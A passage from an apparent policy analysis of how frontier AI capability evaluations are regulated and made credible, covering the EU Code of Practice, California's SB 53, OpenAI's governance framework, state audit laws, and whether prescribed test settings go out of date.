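The 86% is an upper limit on how often companies ignored a finding, because a company that quietly fixed a problem, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. SecureBio reported that OpenAI replaced a model variant after its tests in October, and outsiders often learn of such repairs only from the evaluator. A company's silence still hurts credibility, because outsiders cannot tell whether it fixed the problem. Governments did little more than companies. The Belfer Center researchers found that 40 of the 211 hazards had influenced policy, and only one case involved binding action.

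Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make evaluation results useful now that leading companies have promised evaluators access. Part of the answer is to agree on terms before testing starts. An evaluator could specify the settings, the result that would contradict the developer's conclusion, and a deadline for the company's reply. Without such terms, an evaluator could spend months inside a company and produce a report that no threshold decision depends on.

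### What the law says about test conditions

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter calls for elicitation that is at least state of the art and keeps the risk of under-elicitation low. Testers have to match what realistic attackers could draw out of the model, and use scaffolds and tools like those people will probably use with it.

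This resembles OpenAI's standard and the one Anthropic dropped from the main text of its policy in 2026. It also lets the developer choose the settings, so it wouldn't make two companies' scores easier to compare. Under the Code, companies should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what that means in practice.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, and to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. The law doesn't prescribe a test, a scaffold or a level of effort. It adds credibility mainly by turning a company's own promises into legal duties, which is why the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking state law in their dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

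That gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer whose framework specifies ten attempts per task could be penalized if its staff make eight, while a commitment to "appropriate" testing is much harder to violate. The law could therefore improve compliance with frameworks while leading companies to word them more vaguely.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, to satisfy both SB 53 and the European Code, and keeps it separate from the Preparedness Framework. It defines three capability tiers each for weapons, hacking and loss of control. It also covers harmful manipulation, but sets no tiers for that risk and calls its approach exploratory. The top tier for hacking closely follows the wording of the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold.

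OpenAI promises "state-of-the-art" evaluations against performance levels set in advance and says it will include "appropriate safety margins". It does not specify the size of the margins, the token budget, the number of attempts or the scaffold. It says it "may" consult outside evaluators. A regulator could check whether OpenAI had set its performance levels before testing, but would have trouble showing that a margin was too small.

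The new document also omits the Preparedness Framework's rule about halting development at the Critical level. It says that OpenAI won't deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough. OpenAI describes the two documents as complementary and says that its own practices sometimes go beyond the law. But OpenAI names only the new document as its framework under California law, so a court might not find that SB 53 obliges the company to follow the halt rule.

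New York's RAISE Act, in effect from 1 January 2027, will likewise require large developers to publish safety frameworks. Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. An audit could reveal that a company departed from its framework in ways outsiders would never notice, such as by running tests on the wrong model variant. How much audits improve the credibility of thresholds will depend on the standard the auditor uses. If that standard is the company's own framework, two companies with different test settings could both pass, and so could a company that accurately described a weak test.

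*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rigorous outside assessment of companies' safety and security practices. An auditor in that role could read records of failed runs or ask for a test at ten times the budget. This would provide evidence, absent from any published score, about whether the company's testing was adequate.

Six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also made voluntary commitments. They signed a White House accord on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In early December they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

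The US government's voluntary framework for testing frontier models might also set common conditions. Officials finalised it in August 2026, but according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, they had not published it by 10 September. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects in a commentary that the public won't learn the evaluation criteria or the reasoning behind the results. Even if the framework makes companies test in the same way, outsiders can't use secret conditions to compare published scores.

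Judging by their public terms, none of these rules would make two developers' scores comparable. The European Code could improve each developer's own testing if regulators are willing to argue about what counts as state of the art.

### Do fixed methods go out of date?

Developers' main objection to prescribed settings is that the settings would soon be obsolete, and the record supports this. Anthropic abandoned its numerical rules for elicitation after a year. If a law had prescribed settings in 2023, it might have required five worked examples in every prompt, which would not help a 2026 reasoning model. A token limit that was generous for older models now stops newer ones in the middle of a task.

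An outdated rule is also harmful if companies treat following it as sufficient. A developer could use the legally required scaffold and say it had done its duty, even if its engineers knew of a better one.

This objection applies only to settings that nobody updates. When METR added tasks and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and retested models under the new setup to keep its results comparable. Retesting costs money, and developers eventually withdraw old models, so a long series of results will have gaps. Still, testing a few models under both setups is enough to show how far scores shift, though the shift may differ from model to model.

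A law could use the same approach without naming a scaffold. It could require each developer to test its model under reference conditions that a technical body revises every year, and again under the strongest conditions its own staff can devise. The first score would be used to compare models, and the second to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. ARC Prize already publishes such a pair of scores for its puzzle games, and STREAM lists most of the settings that developers would have to report with their scores.

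Companies would probably tune their models to the reference scaffold, as they do with any well-known test. That would distort the ranking somewhat but do little harm to the threshold decision, which wouldn't depend on the reference score. The second score is harder to regulate, because a developer that wants a low result can always stop looking for a better scaffold. The only real check is an outsider with enough access and time to look for one.

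Reference conditions would also need a body that all the companies trust. AISI and its American counterpart have the expertise, but each belongs to one government, and the American one now faces doubts about its independence. In their open letter, evaluators recommend embedding several organisations and publishing their disagreements. Those disagreements would be useful for threshold decisions. If one team gets 30% and another gets 55% from the same model, a developer whose indicator score is 50% learns that the model can reach it, whichever team used the more standard settings.
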